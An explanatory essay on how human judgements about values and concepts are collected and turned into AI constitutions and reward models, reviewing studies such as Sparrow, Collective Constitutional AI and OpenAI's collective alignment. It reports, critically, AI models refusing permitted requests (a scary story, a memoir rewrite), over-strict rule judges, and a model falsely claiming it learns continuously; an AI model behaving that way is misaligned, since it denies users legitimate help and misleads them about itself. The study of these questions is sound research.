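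The film-studio experiment shows that the pattern isn't limited to intentions or to moral harm. Participants were much more willing to say the executive knew the films would get worse than to say the executive knew they would get better, and the same was true of "believed". Each difference was about one standard deviation. None of the four ways of encouraging reflection noticeably reduced the differences, so asking people to think carefully is unlikely to keep their values out of such answers. This result doesn't rule out Adams and Steadman's explanation, since a person can think hard and still not want to excuse someone.

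A developer who asks whether an assistant "intentionally misled" a user should therefore expect the answers to depend partly on how badly things turned out. To test for this, the developer can write two versions of the case that differ only in the outcome, as Knobe did, and see whether the classification changes. The developer can also ask separately whether anyone deserves blame. If the difference between the versions disappears once people can express disapproval in that second answer, Adams and Steadman were probably right about that case.

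### Why a learner has to know both

A system that learns values from what people do can fail because it misunderstands their concepts. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) formalises this problem, starting from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers from someone's actions which rewards would make those actions sensible. The usual method assumes that the person sees the situation as it really is. Rane and colleagues let the observer consider that the person may have a simplified picture of it, which they call a construal.

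In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows about the building will conclude that she prefers fast food.

The standard observer estimates only the reward function $R$ from the observed behaviour $\zeta$. The improved observer estimates $R$ together with $\tilde T$, the person's picture of how actions lead to results:

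$$P(R, \tilde T \mid \zeta) \propto P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde T)\,P(R, \tilde T)$$

Suppose the observer watches Alice on three days. On two of them the bakery is in the courtyard and she goes to the restaurant. On the third both places are on the open street and she goes to the bakery. Before watching, the observer thinks she is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. Suppose also that when she thinks she can reach both places, she goes to her favourite 90 per cent of the time.

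An observer who assumes she knows about the building multiplies 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.009 for the bakery and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 for the restaurant, and concludes that there is a 10 per cent chance she prefers the bakery. If she doesn't know about the building, though, the two trips to the restaurant are no evidence of her preference, because she had no other choice. Averaging over both possibilities gives 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.455 for the bakery and 0.1 × (0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.091 for the restaurant. Given the same three walks, the chance that she prefers the bakery is now 83 per cent.

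Rane and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the standard observer can do on the real task than the one who allows for construals:

$$\text{performance gap} \le \frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\cdot \max_{s,a}\big\lVert T(\cdot\mid s,a)-\tilde T(\cdot\mid s,a)\big\rVert_1$$

The last factor measures the greatest mismatch between what an action *a* in situation *s* really leads to ($T$) and what the person thinks it leads to ($\tilde T$). $|R|^{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. The limit is 90 times the largest reward times the mismatch when γ is 0.9, and 9,900 times when γ is 0.99. This is a worst case, so it shows that a small misunderstanding can have a very large effect, not that it usually does.

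In computer simulations of similar routes, the standard observer confidently picked the wrong goal when the walker didn't know about the shortcuts, while the improved one picked the right goal. A hundred people then viewed the routes and said whether each walker knew about the shortcuts and which goal the walker preferred. Their answers were much closer to the improved observer's, which suggests that people routinely take others' limited knowledge into account.

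Alice, however, lacks a fact about a building. Rane and colleagues use "concept" broadly enough to include this, and applying their argument to the meanings of words takes a further step. Suppose Ana tells a developer that an AI should never deceive anyone, but approves of the reply about Father Christmas. A learner that classifies the reply as deceptive will infer that she tolerates some deception. But if Ana thinks that joining in a family story is no more deceptive than putting on a puppet show, she hasn't made an exception. The developer can find out by asking her both whether she approves of the reply and whether she considers it deceptive.

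The successful model in the paper infers concepts and values together from the same behaviour, although the word "prerequisite" in the title suggests learning concepts first. Knobe's result gives a reason to prefer learning them together. If people's values affect where they apply a word, a developer cannot fully settle what they mean by it before knowing what they disapprove of.

### How to ask each kind of question

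A developer who needs both answers from the same people should collect the concept-application judgements before any briefing or discussion. Even then, someone who has just called a reply deceptive may be reluctant to approve of it, so it is safer to vary the order of the two questions or ask each question of a separate group. The developer should also store the two answers under different names, because descriptive and normative labels can easily get mixed in training data.

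The recommendations below follow from the arguments and experiments above. No experiment has compared the three columns directly.

| | Value: "Should the AI have said it?" | Concept: "Is it deceptive?" | Both at once: "Is it cruel?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | State who is asking, what the AI knows and what standard to judge by | Describe the exchange fully, without words that classify it | Do the same, and write versions that differ only in how things turned out |
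| Background reading | Give facts about the consequences and the best arguments on each side | Give only facts needed to understand the case, and no definitions unless the rule uses a technical sense | Give facts about the effects, then ask separately what the reply does and whether it is wrong |
| Discussion | Let people exchange reasons, then answer again in private | Collect private answers first; use one-to-one follow-up questions to catch slips, and record both answers | Use it to find out whether people disagree about the effects, the word or the value |

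## What goes wrong when one kind of answer is used for the other?

Suppose a company has a rule that its AI must never deceive anyone, and annotators have already labelled a thousand replies as deceptive or not deceptive. A developer could count every reply labelled deceptive as a violation, without asking the annotators whether it broke the rule. This may overcount violations, even though the rule forbids exactly what the annotators labelled. When researchers used this method with other rules, it produced more violations than people reported when asked directly whether something broke the rule.

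### Labelling features and judging violations

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, invented four codes: a dress code for an office or school, a policy on school meals, a building's rules about dogs, and guidelines for comments on an online forum. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal or obscene language in a comment. For each code, the researchers took 2,000 photos or comments and had 20 online workers label every item in each of two ways.

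Some workers never saw the code and only said whether each feature was present. If a worker marked at least one feature as present, the researchers counted the item as a violation for that worker. Other workers read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then picked the features that justified their answer.

Logically, the two methods should give the same results, but the feature labels implied more violations under all four codes. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. The results differed most often for borderline items. The difference was significant for 63 per cent of the meals whose features workers had disagreed about, compared with 38 per cent of all meals.

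The researchers also tested whether the workers who saw no code had labelled features differently because they lacked context. An outfit that shows a lot of skin for the office, for example, may show very little for a party. Another group labelled features after reading what the labels were for, such as judging whether a dog "would not be out of place in small indoor spaces". Their labels also differed from the direct judgements of violations. For meals and dogs, they didn't differ significantly from the labels given without context.

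Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when they judge violations, because a mistake could hurt someone. Suppose a worker is 60 per cent sure that a dog counts as large. "Yes" is the better guess if the question is only about size. But if the question is whether the owner has broken the rules, a worker who considers a false accusation twice as bad as a missed violation will say yes only when more than two-thirds sure, so they will say no. The researchers present this explanation as one interpretation and did not test it.

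Mistakes that add up across questions could also explain part of the gap. If workers wrongly tick each of three features on 5 per cent of harmless items, and these mistakes are independent, about 14 per cent of harmless items will get at least one tick. A single question about the code gives workers only one chance to make a mistake. The workers who judged violations reported 11 of the 12 features less often, but this doesn't rule out the explanation. They picked features as reasons for a verdict, so anyone who saw no violation had little reason to pick any.

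Both groups decided whether words applied to a case, and the only difference was that one group also had to give a verdict. Neither group judged whether the codes were good. The questions "Is this reply deceptive?" and "Should the AI have said it?" differ more than the two groups' tasks did, so a developer who uses answers to one as answers to the other could make larger errors.

The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels. Classifiers trained on feature labels were worse at predicting direct judgements and wrongly reported more violations. They lost as much accuracy as they would have from corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the training labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the data. For comments, switching to a larger language model improved accuracy by 2.1 per cent, while keeping the small model and training it on direct judgements improved it by 5.5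 per cent. Results for comments varied a lot between training runs, however.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the people who judged violations directly, so the result partly depends on treating their verdicts as correct. If those people were too lenient, the classifiers trained on features might enforce the code better. Balagopalan and colleagues do not say which procedure is right, but argue that an automated judge ought to reproduce human verdicts. In a chatbot with a rule against medical advice, the extra strictness would probably cause unnecessary refusals.

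### Personal views or one guideline

Anyone who collects labels also has to decide whether annotators should express their own views. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation *descriptive* if annotators give their own views, and *prescriptive* if they set those views aside and apply one written guideline. They argue that many datasets follow neither approach properly, so their labels don't clearly record people's views or consistently reflect one standard. (Balagopalan and colleagues use "descriptive" differently, for labelling features.)

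To show the difference, they randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups, all of which labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Fleiss' kappa, in the last column, measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 at chance level and 1 if everyone agrees.

| Question | Guidance | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | None | 73.9% | 0.20 |
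| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" | A short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given only a short definition agreed with each other no more than annotators asked for their personal views, probably because they fell back on their own views. This suggests that constitutions have the same problem, since a principle such as "avoid harmful advice" gives even less guidance than a short definition.

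Röttger and colleagues do not discuss the difference between values and concepts, but their choice between inviting personal views and setting a guideline fits it fairly well. A developer who wants to know people's values should invite personal views, because annotators who apply the company's guideline can only reflect the company's values. Personal views also suit a developer who is asking what users mean by a concept such as "medical advice", but if the company has already defined the concept, a guideline is more suitable.

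A developer could mistake a kappa of 0.78 for evidence that annotators personally consider those posts hateful, when it shows that they followed the guideline. If a developer uses annotators' personal views to enforce a policy, the same post may pass or fail depending on who labelled it.

When annotators share a guideline, disagreement means that somebody misapplied it or that it is unclear, and the developer can correct either problem. But when annotators give personal views, disagreement may reflect a real difference that the developer should keep. Guidelines also have drawbacks, because somebody has to choose the view they express, which can exclude minorities, and because no guideline covers every case.

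*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) adds that annotators usually don't record which guideline they relied on for each item, and proposes storing that guideline with the label. If the company later changed its definition of medical advice, it could find the labels to redo.

### The wording of a rule and its purpose

Even people using the same guideline can apply it differently, because its words may cover a case that its purpose does not. In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. Hart thought the words alone settle clear cases, such as an ordinary car. Fuller asked about a working Second World War truck that local patriots want to mount on a pedestal as a memorial. He thought the rule obviously doesn't forbid this, and that nobody can tell what a rule covers without considering its purpose.

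Struchiner, Hannikainen and de Almeida (2020), in *An experimental guide to vehicles in the park*, ran four studies of how people interpret rules. In one, 272 volunteers read about a restaurant owner who banned dogs after one had run around barking, to spare customers the nuisance. They judged cases such as a stuffed dog, a dog in a realistic pig costume, and a dog so quiet that people mistake it for a toy.

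Across the studies, a rule's wording and purpose both affected whether people thought someone had broken it, but wording had more influence. When conditions favoured spontaneous judgement, people were also influenced by how blameworthy the person seemed. When conditions encouraged analysis, this effect disappeared and people kept more closely to the wording. In experiments by Kneer and colleagues, delays and bonuses barely changed people's answers about knowledge and belief, so judgements about rules may be more sensitive to such conditions than judgements about other concepts. If so, two batches of violation labels could differ only because one group of annotators was more rushed.

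Suppose a parent asks an assistant what "twice daily" means on a child's prescription label. Explaining it might count as medical advice under the wording of the company's rule, but it hardly creates the danger the rule is meant to prevent. A developer can ask annotators separately whether the rule's wording covers the reply and whether the reply creates that danger. If most answer yes to the first question and no to the second, the rule probably needs an exception.

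### When clear cases become rare

People can also change how they apply a word without noticing. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari, Gilbert and colleagues asked people to decide whether each item in a series belonged to a category, then made clear examples rarer. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, they began to see neutral faces as threatening. When unethical requests became rare, they began to judge innocuous requests unethical.

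The researchers say they ran seven such studies, in an account quoted by FEE, an American think tank. The effect persisted when they warned participants about it, and even when they told and paid them to resist it. In a Harvard press release published by Medical Xpress (2018), Gilbert says nobody yet knows what can prevent it.

AI training creates conditions similar to those in these experiments, though the experiments did not involve it. As a chatbot improves, annotators see fewer clearly harmful replies, so they may start to label mildly tactless ones as harmful. A reward model trained on those labels would penalise tactlessness as harm, making the next version of the chatbot even more cautious. The company might think its annotators had become more worried about harm, when only their use of the word had changed.

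A developer can check for this by including the same 20 replies in every batch. If annotators call six of them harmful in January and eleven in June, the replies cannot be the cause. The annotators may have widened their idea of harm because the other replies had become milder, or because of something else, such as a scandal in the news. To find out which, the developer could show the 20 replies to new annotators who have not seen the milder batches.

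### Asking about rules and preferences separately

DeepMind collected the two kinds of answer separately for its research chatbot Sparrow, as Glaese, McAleese and colleagues describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). In one task, people chose the best of several replies. In another, each person received one rule, such as "Do not offer financial advice", tried to make the chatbot break it, and then said whether it had. The researchers trained one reward model to predict preferences and another to predict violations of each of 23 rules.

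When Glaese and colleagues trained the chatbot only on preferences, people liked its replies much more, but it also broke more rules. Training it on both preferences and judgements about rule-breaking reduced violations. When people tried to make the finished system break a particular rule, they succeeded in 8 per cent of conversations. The system did not improve on several rules, including those against medical advice, legal advice and stereotypes. Glaese and colleagues suggest that this was partly because many of the people choosing replies had never worked on the rules task, and may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke rules. They also had less data for these rules.

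Collecting the answers separately doesn't settle how much a rule should count against a preference. When Sparrow chose between several possible replies, it gave each one this score:

$$\text{score} = \frac{e^{r}}{e^{r}+e^{\bar r}} \times \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)^{1/n}$$

Here *r* is the reply's preference score, $\bar r$ is the average preference score, and $q_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule *i*. Suppose all 23 rules count, and a reply certainly follows 22 of them but has only a 10 per cent chance of following the rule against medical advice. The rule part of the score falls only from 1 to about 0.90. If the reply's preference score is half a point above average, its total is about 0.56, higher than the 0.50 of an average reply that breaks no rules. The exponent 1/*n*, which the people who judged the replies had no part in choosing, therefore has a large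 effect on how much one violation matters.

Asking about specific rules also made people agree more. The researchers had people judge the same conversations against a general rule banning any harmful statement and against specific harm rules. On a scale similar to kappa, agreement was 0.37 on whether the chatbot had broken the general rule and 0.53 on whether it had broken any specific rule. The general rule was still useful, because at least 19 of the conversations in which people tried to make the chatbot break it revealed harms that the specific rules had missed.

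Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) write in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* that language models now supply much of the signal for training AI to follow constitutions and model specifications. When a model judges responses, as Claude does when it ranks them using its constitution, whether a response counts as a violation depends on how the model interprets the rule.

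### Models that interpret the same rule differently

To see how consistently models do this, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues gave OpenAI's complete Model Spec to three leading models of 2025 and had each judge whether 5,000 replies complied with it. Claude 4 Sonnet found a problem in 48.1 per cent of the replies, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5 per cent and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5 per cent. Pairs of models agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of the replies, and Fleiss' kappa for all three was 0.42. The researchers designed the requests to bring two values into conflict, so agreement on everyday requests would probably be higher.

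They print three cases in which the models disagreed:

- *The curriculum.* A parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant wrote one. The o3 model accepted the reply because it contained no false statements. Claude objected that leaving out well-established theories made it less factually reliable.
- *The loan.* A user asked how a bank's lending algorithm works, and the assistant gave a simplified example for educational purposes. Claude accepted this, but o3 classified it as financial advice without the necessary disclaimer.
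- *The memoir.* A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the assistant refused. Gemini defended the refusal using a principle that allows an assistant to push back against requests that are bad for the user. Claude objected because another principle allows users to have their own text transformed.

Clearer definitions of "factual" and "financial advice" could settle the disagreements about the curriculum and the loan, but not the one about the memoir, because someone still has to decide which principle takes priority. A kappa of 0.42 combines both kinds of disagreement, so a company can't tell from it whether to improve its definitions or decide a question of values.

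He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, adapted 56 rules from Claude's 2023 constitution. Five openly available models judged whether replies from real conversations followed each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", there was disagreement in more than 85 per cent.

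Part of the disagreement may come from how He and colleagues adapted the rules. Anthropic had written them for choosing the better of two replies, and they turned them into requirements that a single reply either meets or doesn't. It is hard to say whether a soup recipe indicates a desire solely for humanity's benefit, but easier to say which of two replies indicates this more strongly.

The models also varied in how broadly they interpreted rules. "Minimize harm", for example, can cover only physical injury, or hurt feelings and damaged reputations as well. The models tended to interpret rules broadly, but not every rule. When the researchers told all the models to interpret rules in the same way, disagreement generally decreased for the five rules they tested, though the size of the decrease depended on the rule and the instruction.

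Rewording also helped, but it could change what a rule required. One rule said that a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty, and the researchers' software changed this to "not promote or condone". Disagreement between 12 ways of interpreting the rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027, on a scale from 0 for full agreement to 1 for an even split.

Yet a neutral account of Roman slavery would arguably break the original rule but follow the new one. By searching for wording that made interpretations agree, the software in effect settled a value question: whether an AI should condemn slavery whenever the subject comes up. Most of the seven people who compared the two versions saw no substantial change in meaning, but He and colleagues acknowledge that more consistent judgements don't guarantee that a rule still does what its writer intended.

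### A principle that nearly everyone accepts

Suppose 95 out of 100 parents agree that an AI should not give harmful advice. A developer shows all 100 a reply to a father whose baby won't settle at night. The AI has told him to let the baby cry for ten minutes before going in, and 55 parents call this advice harmful. If the developer combines the two results, most parents seem to want the AI to stop giving this advice.

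But some of them may expect lasting damage while others expect a few unpleasant evenings. The next question should therefore fix the consequences: "Suppose the baby cries for ten minutes on three evenings and has no lasting effects. Is the advice harmful?" After that, the developer should ask, "On the same assumption, should the AI have given it?" The parents might answer like this (all the numbers are invented):

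| | The AI should have given it | The AI should not have given it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Not harmful | 63 | 7 | 70 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

When parents are asked to assume the same consequences, the number who call the advice harmful falls from 55 to 30. The 25 who changed their answer had expected something worse to happen. Their new answers are relevant only if that assumption is true, so the developer needs evidence about what crying does to babies.

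The remaining disagreement, 30 against 70, is probably about what "harmful" means. Some parents may count temporary distress as harm, while others count only lasting injury. The developer can test this by asking whether a painful vaccination harms a child.

Only 25 parents want the AI to withhold the advice under these conditions, less than half the number who first called it harmful (55). Twelve call it harmful but would still have the AI give it, perhaps because exhausted parents need help. These twelve want exceptions to a principle that most of them probably accepted. Another seven don't consider the advice harmful but want the AI to withhold it anyway. They may think such advice should come from a nurse, and no definition of harm would address that objection.

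The company now has to decide whether temporary distress counts as harm and when the AI may give advice that causes it. It can write both decisions into a guideline, with this reply as an example, and train annotators to apply it. Another vote on the principle would not help, because 95 of the parents already support it.

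## How are people's answers turned into a constitution or a reward model?

A survey can produce thousands of votes, rankings and comments, which somebody has to turn into written principles or numerical scores before they can be used to train a model. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published an account of doing this. Anthropic asked people to vote on general rules, while OpenAI asked them to rank replies to particular prompts. In both projects, the result depended heavily on what staff did with the answers.

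### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, trained a model on rules that members of the public had proposed and voted on. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024, *Collective Constitutional AI*) recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population by age, gender, income and geography. Participants used the website Polis to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things", and could add their own statements after 30 votes. The researchers supplied 21 statements at the start because people in pilots without examples had often been confused about what to propose.

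Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then took four steps:

1. *Moderation.* They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements they considered irrelevant, and rewrote some clumsy ones. This left 275.
2. *Selection.* They kept the statements with the broadest agreement, until they had 95 distinct ideas.
3. *Merging.* They combined statements that made the same point.
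4. *Rewording.* They turned each statement into an instruction for comparing replies, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The resulting constitution had 75 principles, some of which differed from what people had voted for. For example, participants had voted on whether an AI should endorse torture, slavery or cruelty at all, but the model was told to choose the reply that "least endorses" them, which would favour a mild defence of slavery over a strong one.

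Moderators removed the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was a practical reason in 2023, but an AI agent that can send emails can report a crime, and whether it should is still a question of value.

Merging duplicates affected how much each idea counted, because Constitutional AI draws its principles at random and a topic with more principles has more influence. At least eight of the 75 principles concern truth or accuracy and one concerns people with disabilities, though nobody had asked participants whether truth should count that much more. Huang and colleagues merged duplicates to avoid accidentally giving any idea extra weight, but they acknowledge that some principles probably matter more to people than others and that their method doesn't account for this.

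The researchers also screened out people who didn't follow AI. Participants had to report discussing generative AI with friends or family in the past month and reading news about it in the past four months. Pilots without this filter had produced more spam. The researchers assumed the filter wouldn't bias the sample too much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But having heard of ChatGPT is a much lower bar than either requirement. The filter excluded people with no interest in AI from the vote, even though their doctors or employers may use it.

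### How group-aware consensus works

To choose among the 275 statements, the researchers used a measure that takes account of who agreed as well as how many. Software compared participants' voting records and sorted them into two opinion groups. It then gave each statement *s* a score called *group-aware consensus*, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

$$\text{GAC}(s)=\prod_{g\in G}P(\text{agree}\mid g,s)$$

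Here $G$ is the set of groups, and $P$ is the estimated probability that a random member of group $g$ votes "agree". The score is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group has no members who agree. If 90 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of the other agree that an AI should respect a parent's authority, the score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The effective cut-off was 0.723, so this statement would narrowly miss being included in the constitution.

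Multiplying the two groups' acceptance rates protects the smaller group. Suppose 80 per cent of participants belong to group A and 20 per cent to group B. A statement that 95 per cent of A and 70 per cent of B accept has 90 per cent support overall, but it scores 0.67 and fails. A statement that 86 per cent of each group accepts has less support overall, but it scores 0.74 and passes.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) praises written constitutions for giving the public something it can read and debate, but objects that the collective version is still a kind of majority rule. Group-aware consensus partly answers this objection, because a large group can't push through a statement that a smaller group firmly rejects. But it protects only the groups the software finds from people's overall voting patterns. If wheelchair users vote like everyone else on most statements and object to one, their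 objection will barely affect the average of whichever group they are in.

The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement that 90 per cent of people in every group accept scores 0.81 with two groups, which is enough to pass. If the software divided the same people into four groups, the statement would score 0.66 and fail, even though nobody's vote had changed.

Huang and colleagues chose the cut-off to match the length of Anthropic's existing constitution for Claude. They counted 95 ideas in that constitution and took the highest-scoring statements until they had the same number. They wanted the two constitutions to be comparable, and they thought training was more likely to work if the new one was similar in length. These are reasonable aims for an experiment, but they don't show that a score of 0.723 represents enough public agreement.

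Selecting statements by consensus also leaves out the disputes where guidance would matter most. Participants considered one statement that an AI should put the common good before individual rights, and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Neither got enough agreement across the two groups to be included. *C3AI* (2025), a paper on writing and testing constitutions, lists statements about supporting democracy, protecting free speech and prioritising marginalised communities among the project's most disputed. Users will still ask the model about taxes and censorship, and its answers will depend on the rest of its training.

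### Did the public's principles change the model?

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's own list of 58 principles, and kept everything else the same. They judged that the two documents shared roughly half their concepts. The public constitution placed more emphasis on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often encouraged good behaviour than discouraged bad behaviour.

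| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language and general knowledge | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 |

The Elo scores, calculated with a rating system from chess, are based on the choices of people who talked to two models at once and picked the better response. A model with a 22-point lead wins about 53 per cent of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this difference "only just" significant and treat the models as equivalent, although the evidence on harmlessness slightly favours Anthropic's constitution.

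The public model showed less bias in all nine categories of a social bias test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. The test asks questions that the accompanying text doesn't give enough information to answer and checks whether the model relies on stereotypes. The improvement on disability fits the principle about disabilities, but the researchers trained only one model on each constitution, so they can't say how much of the difference another training run would reproduce. None of the tests directly measured whether the model followed its principles.

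Some of the researchers' sample conversations suggest that it did, with results that voters may not have wanted. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary". When a user asked for "a very scary story about death", the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. People who wanted an AI not to be scary may well have pictured a chatbot that threatens its users, rather than someone asking for a horror story. The voting website gave them no situation to judge, so this is another case of hidden context, and the problem carried over into the constitution.

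Another principle favoured responses that show "learning from mistakes and improvement". When a user asked whether the model could learn new things, it claimed to learn continuously and become smarter with more data. The other model replied that conversations didn't change its knowledge. The principle had led the first model to boast of an ability it lacked, although the same constitution also required truthfulness. The researchers chose these individual examples because the models differed, so the examples show how a principle can produce bad answers but not how often it does.

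### Are the principles clear enough to follow?

Klingefjord and colleagues, who developed Moral Graph Elicitation, object that voting on such statements doesn't reveal what people value. They question whether two people who vote for the same statement, such as "The AI should be fun" or "The AI should not give advice", necessarily hold the same value.

The objection is sound, but neither example appears in the final constitution. Huang and colleagues rejected the statement about advice because too few people agreed with it. The final text has better examples in its instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", is "most worthwhile" or is "most acceptable".

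*Beyond Preferences* (2026) includes clarity among its criteria for judging principles, meaning that people should be able to interpret the wording and intent without ambiguity. These three principles fail that test. For example, a model may have to decide whether rules or a talk is the "most worthwhile" advice for the parent with disobedient children. The principle supplies no standard, so the model has to use its own, and the label will reflect what the model learned elsewhere more than anything the public decided.

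Vagueness also makes the reported level of agreement hard to interpret. The researchers measured polarisation as 1 minus the gap between the shares of people who agreed and disagreed. The median was 0.25, the score a statement would get if 80 per cent agreed, 5 per cent disagreed and the rest passed. They conclude that participants mostly agreed on how chatbots should behave. But Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people may agree on a principle and disagree on how to apply it, as the parents did with harmful advice.

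### OpenAI starts from particular replies

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries reviewed replies to prompts on which reasonable people might differ. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. Each person saw five to 20 prompts, with four replies to each. Three replies represented different opinions on how to answer, and GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, wrote the fourth. Participants ranked the replies and explained their choices. They also rated a list of criteria for a good reply and could add their own.

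Participants did not read the Model Spec. To compare their rankings with it, the researchers built a "Model Spec Ranker", a reasoning model that uses the Spec to rank the same four replies. Its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. The rankings differed most on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

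The 80 per cent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches public opinion. OpenAI had already trained the ranker on human preference data, so its rankings might match people's whatever document it was given. Running the same ranker without the Spec would be a simple check. If its rankings still matched people's 75 per cent of the time, the Spec would account for very little of the match. The rankings also depend on how the ranker interprets ambiguous sentences, and OpenAI accepts that a different model could rank the replies differently.

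Where people and the ranker disagreed most, the researchers looked for changes to the Spec in two ways:

- *Automatically.* A reasoning model read the rankings and explanations, proposed new wording, and tested whether the ranker agreed with people more often when it used that wording.
- *By hand.* A researcher read the answers and drafted a change. A model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported it, contradicted it or didn't mention it.

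The automatic method can handle far more answers, but it missed things. In one conversation, the researcher realised that participants would want the assistant to respond to an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automatic method did not identify this preference.

OpenAI divided the proposals into clarifications, where the Spec was already consistent with what participants wanted but its wording allowed another reading, and changes of principle, where what participants wanted conflicted with the Spec. This resembles the distinction between ambiguity and disagreement, except that it compares people's views with a document. For example, participants might prefer the talk for the disobedient children, while the ranker puts the rules first because of the Spec's line about respecting the user's wishes. An extra sentence would fix the problem if OpenAI never meant that line to cover parenting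 advice, but if it did, the company and the participants disagree about the principle.

### Which proposals did OpenAI accept?

OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally, weighing them against safety policy, planned product changes and practical limits, such as whether a model can reliably infer what a user intends. The company warns that proposals to change rules higher in the Spec's hierarchy are less likely to succeed, so the public can influence a default more easily than a hard rule.

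According to LLMBase's *OpenAI collective alignment model spec update*, one of the changes OpenAI adopted clarified which political discussion the Spec permits. The summary also describes two changes that participants supported but OpenAI did not adopt. OpenAI refused to allow more political content tailored to the user because someone could use it to target large numbers of people individually, and it postponed allowing erotica for consenting adults pending more research and product work.

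There is a good argument for the first refusal. Participants judged one reply to one user, while a rule applies to millions of conversations. A person can consistently think that one tailored message is harmless and oppose a system that produces a million of them. OpenAI itself lists among the study's limits that people judged replies without weighing one principle against another, such as sexual content against children's safety or emotional dependence.

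This argument shows that the rankings don't settle the matter, but not what participants would have wanted after hearing about the risk. OpenAI could have described the danger of mass targeting to them and asked again, but its staff weighed that danger on their behalf. OpenAI also didn't show participants the final proposals, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised their own views in them. The company calls for more context, more time to deliberate and more expert input before larger changes.

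### Turning reasons into scores

The study's participants also wrote and rated criteria, which can be turned into a reward more directly. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) turned them into a *rubric* for each prompt, a list of things a good reply should do or avoid. For each prompt, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this) and could then add their own. A language model helped remove unusable entries, leaving 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria.

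To score a reply, the researchers check which criteria it meets. Each one contributes

$$\bar r \times n^{1/4}$$

where $\bar r$ is its average rating and $n$ is the number of people who rated it. They add up the contributions and divide by the highest total a reply could reach.

The fourth root gives criteria rated by more people only slightly more weight. If 16 people give a criterion an average rating of 6, it contributes 6 × 2 = 12. If one participant writes a criterion that nobody else sees and rates it 10, it contributes 10. One person's idea can therefore count for nearly as much as the view of 16 people. Some of these ideas may be excellent, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone else shares them.

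The full rubrics also contain contradictions. For a prompt about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one criterion asked for those advantages alone, without moral or religious commentary. Another asked for an assessment of the effects on gender equality. The researchers made a shorter version of each rubric, with up to four highly rated, compatible criteria. The short version for this prompt requires the reply to mention gender equality and omits the instruction to keep to the user's question. Some criteria had to be dropped, and dropping this one settled a dispute about how far an AI should go beyond what a user asks. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short rubrics often reflect the dominant views among their participants.

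Unlike most of the methods discussed so far, this one has been tested against people's later choices. In a follow-up study, 982 people, 297 of them new participants, ranked new replies to 140 of the prompts. The reply with the higher score won a little over 60 per cent of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75 per cent of the time. The lower figure for individuals is to be expected, because people disagree with each other and no single score can match them all. The short rubrics did about as well as the full ones.

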